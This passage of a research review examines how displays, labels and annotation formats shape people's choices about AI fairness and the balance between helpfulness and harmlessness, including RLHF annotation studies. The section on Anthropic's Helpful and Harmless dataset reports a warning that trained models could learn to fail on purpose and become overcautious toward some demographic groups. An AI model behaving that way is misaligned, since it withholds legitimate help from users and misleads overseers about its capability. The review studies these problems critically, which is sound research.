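The correct warning raised the fair model's share from 38.0% to 54.2%. The false warning lowered it from the same 38.0% to 25.4%, even though the bars for men and women in the labelled model were equal. Gaba and colleagues again tested resamples instead of people, but the effects are still large in a rough check that counts each of the 209 participants as a single choice, at about 3.4 and 2.8 standard errors.

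This is strong evidence that a few words can change which model people choose. But the label adds a claim to the chart, so the effect is not purely one of format. The correct label repeats what the bars show, that the model treats the genders differently, but also calls the difference unfair. The false label contradicts the bars, but participants may have thought its writer knew something about the model that its past returns did not show, which would make believing the label reasonable.

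Participants could also compare labelled and unlabelled charts, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing and chosen accordingly. In ordinary use, a buyer would see only one version of a warning, which might weaken the effect, or strengthen it if the buyer had no unlabelled chart for comparison.

The difference between correct and false labels matters for AI dashboards because labels often depend on cutoffs. A developer might label every version below 75% helpfulness "refuses too often". C, at 70%, would get the label, but D, at 75%, would not. If buyers responded as the investors did, C would lose support even though they could already see its score, and a small error in D's score could determine whether it gets the label. Gaba and colleagues recommend consulting the people affected before using such warnings, because a wrong one could do considerable harm.

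### Understanding a trade-off and picking a balance

A display can also help people understand a trade-off without recommending either side. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, built an interface for choosing among models that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A *false positive* is a defendant wrongly predicted to reoffend, and a *false negative* is one wrongly predicted not to. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

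Users moved a slider to set how high a defendant's estimated risk must be before the model predicts reoffending. They could also choose a point on a Pareto front between total mistakes and *disparity*, the difference in the number of mistakes between two groups. On the front for black and white defendants, reducing disparity from 158 to 21 raised total mistakes from 1,253 to 1,651, or almost three extra mistakes for each unit of disparity removed.

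Everyone who used the interface had the same controls, but they saw the results of their choices in different forms. One group saw a *confusion matrix*, a grid that sorts predictions into two kinds of correct answer and two kinds of mistake, with a dot for each defendant. Another group read the same counts in sentences. A third group had no interface and went straight to the questions. The researchers analysed data from 286 people recruited online.

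| Condition | People | Correct answers about trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| No interface | 107 | 36.7% |
| Confusion matrix | 93 | 55.8% |
| Text | 86 | 65.6% |

Both interfaces clearly helped. Scores were 10 points higher with text than with the matrix. This difference was not statistically significant, but the two interfaces may still differ in how well they work. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard errors, runs from about 1 point in favour of the matrix to 21 points in favour of text. The score is also based on only two questions.

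People were poor judges of their own understanding. Those without an interface rated their understanding of the trade-offs at 5.3 out of 7, and those with one rated theirs about 0.2 points higher, which was not a significant difference.

People with an interface then picked the model that best matched their values. Of these, 29.4% chose the slider setting with the fewest total mistakes. On the front, 21.8% minimised disparity, 16.8% minimised total mistakes, and most of the rest leaned towards reducing disparity. This suggests that people with the same information want very different balances between disparity and total mistakes.

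However, the controls may have contributed to the pattern. The setting with the fewest mistakes was also in the middle of the slider, so the 29.4% may include people who chose it for its position. The two most popular choices on the front were at its ends, which are easy to find and justify. Testing a different layout of the same controls could help separate these explanations.

Yu and colleagues reported the choices of both groups together, so the results do not show whether the matrix and the text led people to different models. They compared the formats only on understanding and on how much people felt the interface had helped them find a suitable model. Those ratings were nearly identical, at 5.54 for the matrix and 5.64 for text.

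The paper also contradicts itself about which mistakes people preferred to avoid. It defines reducing false negatives as releasing fewer defendants who will reoffend. It then reports that, among people away from the middle of the slider, more chose to reduce false negatives, but explains that these people prioritised releasing defendants who might reoffend, which is the opposite of its definition. Either the explanation or the labelling of the two sides is wrong, so the result does not reliably show whether people preferred to detain too many defendants or too few.

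After using an interface, 22.3% of people trusted the predictions more and 25.1% trusted them less. Answering the questions without an interface also changed trust for 30%, so part of the change came from thinking about the subject. Some people trusted the algorithm more once they understood it, while others were disturbed that someone could adjust it to produce almost any result. One participant thought 70% accuracy was fairly good, while another said the same figure made the tool less trustworthy.

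Yu and colleagues also interviewed six experts in criminal justice and related fields, who saw both forms. One preferred the text because the dots drew too much attention, while another found it hard to follow the trade-offs without seeing the dots change. Overall, the experts did not favor either form.

### When the two displays contain different information

van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, asked a question from an earlier stage of development. Participants decided whether an algorithm that predicts reoffending or loan default should use a given *predictor*, such as a person's age or number of past convictions. The researchers recruited 80 people and analysed 75. About half saw the data on each predictor as text and half as a scatterplot.

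Participants were less willing overall to include predictors when they saw scatterplots instead of text, but the effect depended on the predictor. Scatterplots made them less willing to include predictors specific to the decision, such as loan amount, but more willing to include age. In the lending scenario, the researchers' statistical model implies that text roughly doubled the odds of including a decision-specific predictor and more than halved the odds of including age. A designer therefore could not rely on scatterplots to make people stricter about every predictor.

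The comparison also tested more than format, because the text summarised the data in three subgroups while the scatterplot showed every record. The underlying data were identical, as van Berkel and colleagues say, but the displays did not give readers the same information. The scatterplot showed unusual cases and how much two groups overlapped, which nobody could work out from the three summaries. The text gave figures that would take a lot of work to extract from thousands of dots. A cleaner test would plot only the three summaries, or give both groups of participants the full data along with the summaries.

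The researchers suggest that scatterplots made predictors seem less fair by making differences between groups more visible. Confusion is another possible explanation, since someone who can't tell what a predictor does may prefer to leave it out. People who saw separate scatterplots for different outcomes, such as repaid and unpaid loans, were less confident than the others, and some said the graphs were hard to read. Confusion would not easily explain the opposite result for age, though people may have had opinions about using age before they saw any data.

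Van Berkel and colleagues conclude that scatterplots lowered perceived fairness, but they tested the effect of format on participants' decisions to include or exclude predictors. Participants also rated fairness from 0% to 100%. These ratings were closely related to the decisions, averaging 76.9% for included predictors and 25.0% for excluded ones, but the researchers did not report a comparison of the ratings by format. Participants also did not learn how much accuracy the algorithm would lose without each predictor, so their decisions do not show how the display affected the amount of accuracy they would give up for fairness.

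### When better understanding lowers trust

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found that a clearer display made people trust a biased model less, although designers often hope that clarity will increase trust. They showed 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, how an algorithm had decided seven loan applications. The main model was much more likely to recommend loans for men than for women. Different groups saw different visual explanations of how facts such as education, working hours and sex had affected each decision.

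In the first part of the study, which compared six existing kinds of explanation, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less (r = −0.28). The researchers traced this to perceived bias, because people who understood the model better noticed more bias, and those who noticed more bias trusted it less. Understanding had no clear remaining effect on trust once the analysis accounted for perceived bias.

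That correlation could have other causes, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three controlled experiments. They measured differences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What the researchers changed | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated each factor's influence explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
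| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Changed the design to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first change is the closest to a format effect. It showed figures for a factor's influence when people moved the mouse over the chart. Otherwise, they had to estimate that influence from how much a line or a set of bars varied, as a tutorial had taught them to do. The change mainly saved them work, so in Larkin and Simon's terms it made the same inferences quicker and easier.

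The last change is more worrying, because people trusted the same biased model slightly more when the design made its bias harder to notice. But that design also had extra charts showing how the decision would change for other values, and the design that made bias easier to notice had no axes.

The evidence for the smaller effects is also weaker than it looks. With about 75 people per version, a difference of 0.20 is only a little over one standard error, yet the researchers report p-values below 0.001 for both perceived bias and trust. The test probably counted each person's answers about the seven applicants separately, because p-values this low would otherwise be hard to reach with effects of the reported size. The large gain in understanding and the rise in trust for the fairer model would still be significant if the test counted each person once.

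Participants rated their trust in one model and did not choose between models. Someone who trusts a biased model less might still prefer it to a fairer model that makes more mistakes. Self-interest also mattered, as in the investment game. People trusted the model much more when they thought it would lend to them or rightly refuse to.

More detail about a model does not always make people more suspicious of it. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people eight of its predictions and varied how much accurate but unhelpful information came with them. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw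 accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's own scores.

People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also trusted it more than people with the least information did. In the group with the least information, 43% mentioned possible problems with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the exact differences are uncertain. Ratings of gender bias and overall ethics did not differ significantly between groups.

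Explicit figures lowered trust in the loan model because they showed that sex had influenced the decisions. The extra details about the bar exam made it seem that the model considered grades and test scores, when it used only race and gender. Two dashboards can therefore be equally accurate and have opposite effects on trust, depending on whether they help the reader see the problem.

The accuracy statistics also lacked a baseline for comparison. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but because most candidates pass the exam, a rule that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. With both figures, participants could have seen that the simpler rule was more accurate and treated every group the same.

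## Evidence from human ratings of helpful and harmless answers

The people in the experiments so far judged finished models or the data behind them. *Annotators*, who are paid to rate or compare AI outputs, influence the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness earlier, because developers train models on their judgements. A screen that led annotators to put more weight on harmlessness could make a model more cautious with everyone who later uses it. Nobody seems to have tested the display of this trade-off directly, so the nearest evidence comes from researchers who changed the question, the answer scale or the annotators' training.

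### How a judgement becomes training data

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get rid of a wasps' nest. One answer explains how to use an insecticide, and the other says only to call a pest controller. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators see both answers and pick one. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores any answer, and then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly.

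The usual reward model assumes that the chance of picking an answer depends on how far its score is above the other answer's score:

P(first answer picked) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If 60% of annotators pick the insecticide answer, the best-fitting scores differ by 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. If another wording of the question led 60% to pick the pest-controller answer, the gap would be the same size in the other direction, and training would push the assistant towards caution. Careless clicks that favour neither answer only shrink the gap, but a format effect can reverse it. If the same format effect appears in thousands of comparisons, collecting more of them won't remove it.

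The question annotators are asked also determines what they can express. Anthropic built its widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset in two parts. For one, annotators picked the more helpful of two answers. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two, based only on harm. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 conversations that the dataset treats as the harmless choice. By their classification, the model had declined or explained the problem in only 11.8% of the conversations they annotated. In 44.5% it had failed to give a useful reply, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the request, and in 43.7% it had given a harmful answer that was less bad than the alternative.

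An annotator who prefers nonsense to instructions for a crime has answered Anthropic's question correctly. But the reward model's training data show only that the nonsense was preferred, not that both answers were poor. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that models trained on such choices could learn to fail on purpose. They also trained three older models on the dataset and found that this could make the models more overcautious about some demographic groups than others. They had noticed that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the data, so the subjects of the requests, as well as the question annotators were asked, may have affected this result.

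### Two questions instead of one

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked about the two objectives separately. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared pairs of answers to the same request, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the wasps' nest example, an annotator could rate the insecticide answer as more helpful and the other as more harmless, without deciding which was better overall. The safety marks also let annotators record that both answers were unsafe, which Anthropic's question did not allow.

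The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness comparisons. They trained a *cost model* C on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety marks, so that a positive cost means an unsafe answer. They then trained the assistant to solve this problem:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The developer sets the limit on cost by choosing d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. The algorithm maximises R − λC, so λ is the exchange rate between reward (R) and cost (C). The algorithm raises λ while the assistant exceeds the limit and lowers it once the assistant is within the limit. Annotators never state this exchange rate, which depends on the limit the developer sets.

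Over three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers to the researchers' test requests fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. To test the effect of asking about helpfulness and safety separately, Dai and colleagues had annotators give a single overall preference for answers from the first round. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

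The higher figures suggest that the separate questions were clearer or easier, which is an advantage. They don't show that the resulting balance is better, because the separate questions leave out how to weigh help against harm, which people with different values disagree about. Suppose every annotator thinks the insecticide answer is more helpful and the pest controller answer more harmless, but 60% care more about the harm and 40% care more about the help. Agreement on each separate question is then 100%, but on the overall question, two annotators chosen at random agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The lower figure reflects a real division of opinion about the balance, which the two 100% scores don't measure. Those scores would be the same whether a developer set a strict limit on harm or a loose one.

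Agreement with the researchers has the same weakness. When they inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones. So annotators followed the guidelines more closely when they judged one objective at a time. But if the guidelines themselves favoured caution too much, annotators who followed them perfectly would reproduce the error.

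The form of the question seemed to affect the model's behaviour. Training on the overall preferences made the model notably more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than the new method did. However, the researchers changed the training method along with the labels, since only the new method limited the cost score. They also combined the separate reward and cost scores at seven fixed exchange rates, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as letting λ adjust. At least part of the improvement therefore came from how they combined the scores.

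Separate scores can also mislead the developer who sets the limit. Under the formula above, the gap between two scores depends on how many annotators agree, not on how much the difference matters to them. If 95% of annotators think one answer is slightly more helpful, the fitted gap in reward is 2.94. If 60% think the same answer is far more dangerous, the comparisons alone give a gap in cost of 0.41. At an exchange rate of one to one, the slight gain in helpfulness would outweigh the large but disputed harm. The safety marks reduce this problem by showing which answers are unsafe, but they don't record how unsafe those answers are.

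### Rating one answer or choosing between two

Developers also decide whether annotators score answers individually or compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same answers. In the first format, annotators rated a single answer from 1 to 7. In the second, they picked the better of two answers or called them equal. In both, they were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their personal judgement. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer in each pair had also won the direct comparison.

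| Result for 500 pairs judged by people | Share |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats therefore disagreed in 59.4% of the human comparisons. That figure comes from the paper's detailed results, which give 58% for GPT-3.5, the language model that judged another 42,000 pairs. The paper's introduction swaps the two percentages.

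Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 27.5% of the pairs, the ratings tied but the direct comparison had a winner. The way people use the scale explains some of these ties. About 80% of the answers received more than 4 out of 7, so most ratings were 5, 6 or 7. An annotator who would ideally give one answer 5.6 and the other 6.4 has to give both a 6, but could easily choose the second if the two appeared together. Disagreement caused by this rounding doesn't mean the annotator's preference changed, and a finer scale might remove much of it.

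Rounding can't explain the 17.5% of pairs in which the ratings differed but the direct comparison was a tie. Somebody who rates answers one at a time may be stricter with one than with the next, which could produce such differences. Rounding also can't easily explain the pairs in which the two formats produced opposite winners, which make up about a third of the pairs in which both formats had a winner. Bansal and colleagues found that the answers in pairs with conflicting verdicts were closer in quality, which fits the expectation that preferences are less stable when neither option is clearly better.

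People also disagree when the format stays the same. The researchers compared a fourth annotator's direct comparisons with the majority verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, and scoring the ratings against the direct comparisons in the same way gives 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). The two formats therefore matched about as well as one person matched a group using a single format. This comparison is rough, because an individual's verdict is noisier than a majority's. But much of the 59.4% disagreement between formats could have appeared if people had done the same task twice, so that rate alone is not evidence of a format effect.

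A format effect would be more convincing if it consistently favoured one kind of answer, but the paper's examples conflict. In the abstract's example, people rated a denser answer higher but preferred accuracy when comparing answers. In the main text's example, people who compared the answers preferred the denser one, while those who rated it marked it down. A developer therefore can't tell from these examples which answers a rating scale would favour.

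The researchers later tested for effects on models by training one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its direct comparisons. For each of 553 new requests, a base model generated 64 answers, and the researchers selected the one that each reward model scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The figures below show how many percentage points each reward model added to the base model's win rate.

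| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Rating each answer from 1 to 7 | +5.0 | +4.3 |

A developer who tested the two systems with direct comparisons would pick the one trained on comparisons, while a developer who used ratings would see almost no difference between them. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 did the judging, and it remained when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training. The pattern is uncertain, however. If each request counts as one independent judgement, the 5.9-point difference in the first row is about two standard errors, and the change between the rows is only about 1.6 standard errors.

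Even if the pattern is real, it concerns overall answer quality. In most pairs, the annotators did not weigh a helpful but risky answer against a cautious one, and the researchers did not report which format gave harmlessness more weight. Rating one answer is also a different task from choosing between two, and it shows people less information at once. Contingent weighting and evaluability theories both predict that these differences can matter, even if the screen layout does not.

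### Teaching annotators which rule to follow

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed annotators' judgements. A training algorithm needs a *preference model*, an assumed rule for how people's values lead to their choices. If people follow a different rule, the algorithm will infer their values incorrectly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the assumed rule, whereas researchers usually look for a more realistic one.

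They used a driving game on a grid. The main version awarded 50 points for reaching a destination and took away 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move usually cost a point, and a coin added one. The researchers taught participants these points and then showed them pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long. Two rules for choosing between routes are:

- *Partial return*: prefer the route that scores more points within the moves shown.
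- *Regret*: prefer the route that falls less far short of the best possible play.

Suppose one route collects two coins but ends 8 moves from the destination, while the other collects none and ends 4 moves away. They score −1 and −3, so the first has the higher partial return. If the best possible future score is 50 minus one point per remaining move, adding it brings the totals to 41 and 43, so the second has the lower regret. An algorithm that assumed people choose by partial return would take a preference for the second route as evidence that they dislike coins.

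In the largest experiment, people saw each route with either its partial return or its regret beside it, and were not told to use the number. The comparison group saw only the routes. Both displays moved choices towards the matching rule. The other experiments used methods that could also be used when nobody knows the true points. The researchers either taught people to calculate one of the quantities and practise using it, or reworded the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, they asked which one reflected "better decision-making".

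| What changed | Rule encouraged | People (changed group / comparison group) | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the algorithm learn the points better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Number shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
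| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly, p < 0.05 | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The first experiment comes closest to testing format. Participants knew the points and could see the map, so they could in principle have worked out both numbers themselves. The display saved them a calculation, as showing gallons per 100 miles beside miles per gallon does for car buyers, and they chose in line with the numbers shown. But they may also have assumed that the researchers printed a number because they wanted people to use it. Participants also judged different pairs of routes, and the mix varied between groups, so some of the difference could come from the routes.

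Training people in the regret rule did not carry over to a new game with different points. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and participants trained in it reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. People also tended to follow the regret rule without training, which left less room for improvement.

Rewording had the weakest effect, and not always the intended one. In another version of the game, with 10 people in each group, tunnels carried the vehicle to random places. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the points scored so far and the prospects from where a route ended, including the effects of luck. It did not move them significantly towards that rule, but it did move them significantly towards judging by regret. The question about better decision-making, which targeted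 regret, had no significant effect. A developer who rewords a question to encourage one way of judging can therefore encourage another.

These p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Except in the experiment that displayed the numbers, each group had 9 or 10 people who made about 50 choices each. The tests treat every choice as independent, although one person's choices are related. This matters most for the small effect of the question about immediate outcomes.

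The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or preferring a route that hit a sheep to one that did not. In the first question experiment, they excluded 33 of 60. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people in the comparison group, 9 of 19 who had learned partial return and 1 of 11 who had learned regret. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

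The driving game is very different from judging chatbot answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training uses single answers, where the differences between these rules largely disappear. They expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks, such as conversations with many turns. The game also combined everything into one score. The researchers had already set how many coins a sheep was worth, so participants didn't have to decide that themselves.

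### Annotators who contradict themselves

If people have no settled view of an answer, a better question may not elicit one. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in existing data. In one dataset, an annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, PluriHarms, people rated the harm of requests from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For three pairs of requests the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

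The researchers report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. To measure consistency, they sorted the requests into themes and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of requests. People in the more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average. To simulate majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and called it harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They then compared the results for all annotators with those for each half.

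This supports the idea that the choice of annotators can affect how cautious a model becomes, but the size of the effect is unclear. The researchers report in their appendix that 17 requests changed verdict when they used only the more consistent half of annotators and 11 when they used only the less consistent half, but they don't explain there how either count leads to 18.6%. "Removing inconsistent annotators" here means dropping half of all annotators, not a few careless ones. Groups of five can also produce different majorities by chance when a request is borderline.

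The abstract also states that filtering moved average ratings by more than 13 points, but 13.19 is the difference between the two halves' average ratings. If the halves are equally large, dropping one moves the overall average by half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

It is also uncertain whether the consistent half judged better. Requests within a theme can differ in how harmful they are, so someone who gives a mild story about animal cruelty 40 and a graphic one 95 looks less consistent on this measure than someone who rates everything on the subject at 95. Filtering could therefore remove people who read carefully and keep those who react only to the subject. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

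These contradictions also differ from a format effect. In PluriHarms, annotators judged different requests on the same scale. Someone who reacts to the phrase "ignoring alarms" is responding to the content, and would do so if it appeared in a table or a chart.

The researchers came closer to testing format in a survey of 15 people. Some items asked about the same answer with both "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?" But the main results concern two pairs of reworded requests about harm. The average rating moved by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the change was significant for one of them. Only about 13% of people changed any rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift. The survey provides little evidence about how question wording affects annotators.

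### Should developers shape annotators' answers?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that an interface can change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. If an algorithm misinterprets people's choices, helping them answer in a way it can interpret could produce a system closer to what they want. In the driving game, the algorithm usually recovered the points more accurately after the researchers had influenced people's choices. Training people in partial return was an exception. It made their choices follow the rule more closely, but the algorithm learned less useful points from them.

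Developers also can't avoid influencing annotators, because someone has to write the question, choose the scale and decide how many answers to show. Anthropic's question about which answer was more harmful gave annotators little opportunity to object to nonsense, though no one seems to have intended this. If every interface affects how annotators respond, it seems better to choose one deliberately and test its effects than to accept whatever effects it has.

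The distinction between values and their expression may not hold outside the game. The researchers told participants how many points everything was worth, so they could check whether the algorithm had recovered those values. An annotator comparing two answers about insecticide has no such list, and may work out how much the risk matters only while comparing them. If the developer asks which answer "reflects more responsible judgement", the wording may determine how much weight the annotator gives the risk, and the algorithm later treats that weight as the annotator's own. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the problem as partly political, because it concerns whose judgements count as human values and how developers obtained them.

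Annotators may also try to influence the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Lauren Treiman and others in which people changed their behaviour when they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. So answers to a neutral question may not show what people would choose for themselves. This weakens the case for treating an untouched interface as the standard, but it doesn't entitle the developer to replace the annotators' view of how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness.

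The case for shaping annotators' judgments is strongest where the developer can check the result without assuming the answer. If annotators are trained to notice a false claim about insecticide, the developer can test whether they find more false claims. Training them to give safety twice the weight of helpfulness would probably make them agree more with each other and with the developer, but only because they had learned the developer's weighting. Higher agreement could then be a sign that the values came from the interface.

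Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of judgements, each under a different rule, because each can contain information that the others lack. For assistants, one group could judge helpfulness, another harmlessness and a third the overall balance. The first two sets would help a reward model measure each quality, and the third would record disagreement about how to trade one for the other. Safe RLHF collects the first two kinds of judgement but leaves the balance to whoever sets the limit on harmfulness. That person would still have to compare possible limits and their consequences, and the way these are displayed could influence the choice.

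## User studies of tools for exploring trade-offs

Someone who sets a limit on harmful answers could compare the possible limits in a fixed table or chart, or in an interactive tool where each action changes what they see next. Unlike readers of the same table, people using the same tool may see different options and stop searching at different points. If people choose differently with a tool than with a chart, the display is rarely the only reason, because the task or the options they happened to see may also have affected their choices.

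Tools also differ in how people use them. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) reviews the established methods. With a *reference-point* method, a developer sets a target, such as 88% helpfulness and 92% harmlessness, and the software looks for versions close to it. With NIMBUS, the developer looks at one version and marks which objectives should improve and which may get worse. Other tools let people move along the Pareto front, set limits, compare pairs or describe what they want in words. Each tool needs a rule for choosing which options to show next in response, and that rule can affect the final choice as much as the way the trade-offs are drawn.

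### Learning from a point on a curve

In one recent method, people choose points on hypothetical trade-off curves. The method concerns *differential privacy*, a way of training a model on personal records while limiting what the model can reveal about any one person. A number, ε, sets the limit: apart from a small allowance for rare failures, adding or removing one person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. That is about 1% more likely at ε = 0.01 and about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more random noise in training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

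Yang, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, wanted to find a user's preferred balance between privacy and accuracy without training models at every privacy level. In their experiments, finding the best accuracy at a single privacy level took 20 rounds of tuning. They therefore assume that the curve of best accuracy against privacy level is S-shaped and estimate it from a few points. For a very simple model with one input, they derive an accuracy of 1 − 0.5e^(−Cε), where C is a constant and a higher ε means less privacy. Accuracy is 50% when ε is 0, the same as a coin toss, and approaches 100% as ε grows. This curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of ε, and similar curves fitted their results on six real datasets.

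They also need a formula for what the user wants. They rescale privacy and accuracy so that each runs from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best value, and assume that the user tries to maximise

U = min(privacy / w, accuracy / (1 − w))

Here w is the weight on privacy. Only the objective that is further behind, relative to its weight, affects the score. The software then works as follows:

1. It starts with a range of plausible weights and a range of plausible fronts.
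2. It draws a hypothetical front, selecting the one for which the user's answer should most improve the final recommendation.
3. The user picks their favourite point on that curve.
4. The software raises the probability of weights that fit the pick and lowers the probability of the others.
5. It selects a promising privacy level, trains a real model at that level and updates its estimate of the real front.
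6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, then recommends the point with the highest expected U.

Suppose the front is a straight line on which privacy and accuracy add up to 1. A user who picks 0.6 for privacy and 0.4 for accuracy probably gives privacy a weight of about 0.6. A comparison between two options would reveal less, because someone who prefers 0.5 on both objectives to 0.8 for privacy and 0.2 for accuracy could give privacy any weight below about 0.71.

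The software also allows for careless picks by assuming that the chance of picking a point is proportional to e^(U/0.2). For a user with a weight of 0.6, the ideal point on the straight line has a U of 1, and the point halfway along has 0.83. The user would pick the ideal point only 2.3 times as often as the halfway point, so a single pick isn't enough to determine the weight.

Yang and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. It estimated the users' weights more accurately than the competing methods. In a separate test, pairs the software selected carefully were about as informative as random curves, which supports the idea that choosing a point on a curve reveals more than choosing between two options.

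But the simulated users followed the formula that the software assumed, and their weights came from its starting distribution. Real people may choose differently. For example, a developer might always pick the point where a curve starts to bend. Because each hypothetical curve bends in a different place, those picks would reflect the curves more than the developer's preferences. People who work out their preferences while choosing may also be influenced by seeing trade-offs that no real model has.

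The user also has to set the range of privacy levels in advance, and this affects what a weight means. A privacy score of 0.5 corresponds to an ε of about 0.07 if the range runs from 0.01 to 0.5, but to 0.4 if it runs from 0.01 to 16. Two users who choose the same weight could therefore get different recommendations because they set different ranges.

### The formula behind a slider

Yang and colleagues avoided a weighted sum because it works badly on an S-shaped front. For nearly all weights, the highest sum was at one of the two ends. If a slider set the weight, moving it would change almost nothing along most of the track, and then the result would jump from one extreme to the other. Users might conclude that no moderate setting exists.

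Their own formula has a different problem with short lists. Suppose a developer applies it to versions A, B and C, rescaling each objective so that the worst score on the list is 0 and the best is 1. A scores 0 on harmlessness and C scores 0 on helpfulness, so U is 0 for both, and B is best at every weight between 0 and 1. With the weighted sum from the first section, B was best on only a sixth of the track, yet the two sliders could look identical on the screen.

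### Setting limits

Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, tested a tool called Active-MoSH on people. For each objective, users set a *hard bound*, which no option may cross, and a *soft bound*, a target they would like to reach. After each change, the software shows a few new options.

The software treats a moved limit as a sign of interest in options close to it. If a developer raised the minimum harmlessness from 75% to 88%, the software would rank versions near 88% highest. This assumption may be wrong, since the developer might only want to rule out A and be just as interested in a version with 95%. Another part of the software reduces the risk of missing good options by searching slightly beyond the limits for any that would bring a worthwhile gain.

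In one study, 21 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose AI-generated photos for magazine covers. The photos differed in realism and in how vivid the colours were. Each worker used four methods (limits, pairwise comparisons, full rankings and partial rankings) and then rated them from 1 to 5.

| Method | Mental effort | How well it let them express preferences |
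|---|---|---|
| Limits (Active-MoSH) | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Partial ranking | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 2.58 |

By the second round, the options people saw with Active-MoSH were closer to the goal than those they saw with pairwise comparisons or full ranking (both p = 0.05 after correction for multiple tests). The difference from partial ranking was not significant (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues also call Active-MoSH significantly more expressive than all three alternatives, but the p-value for the comparison with partial ranking was 0.06.

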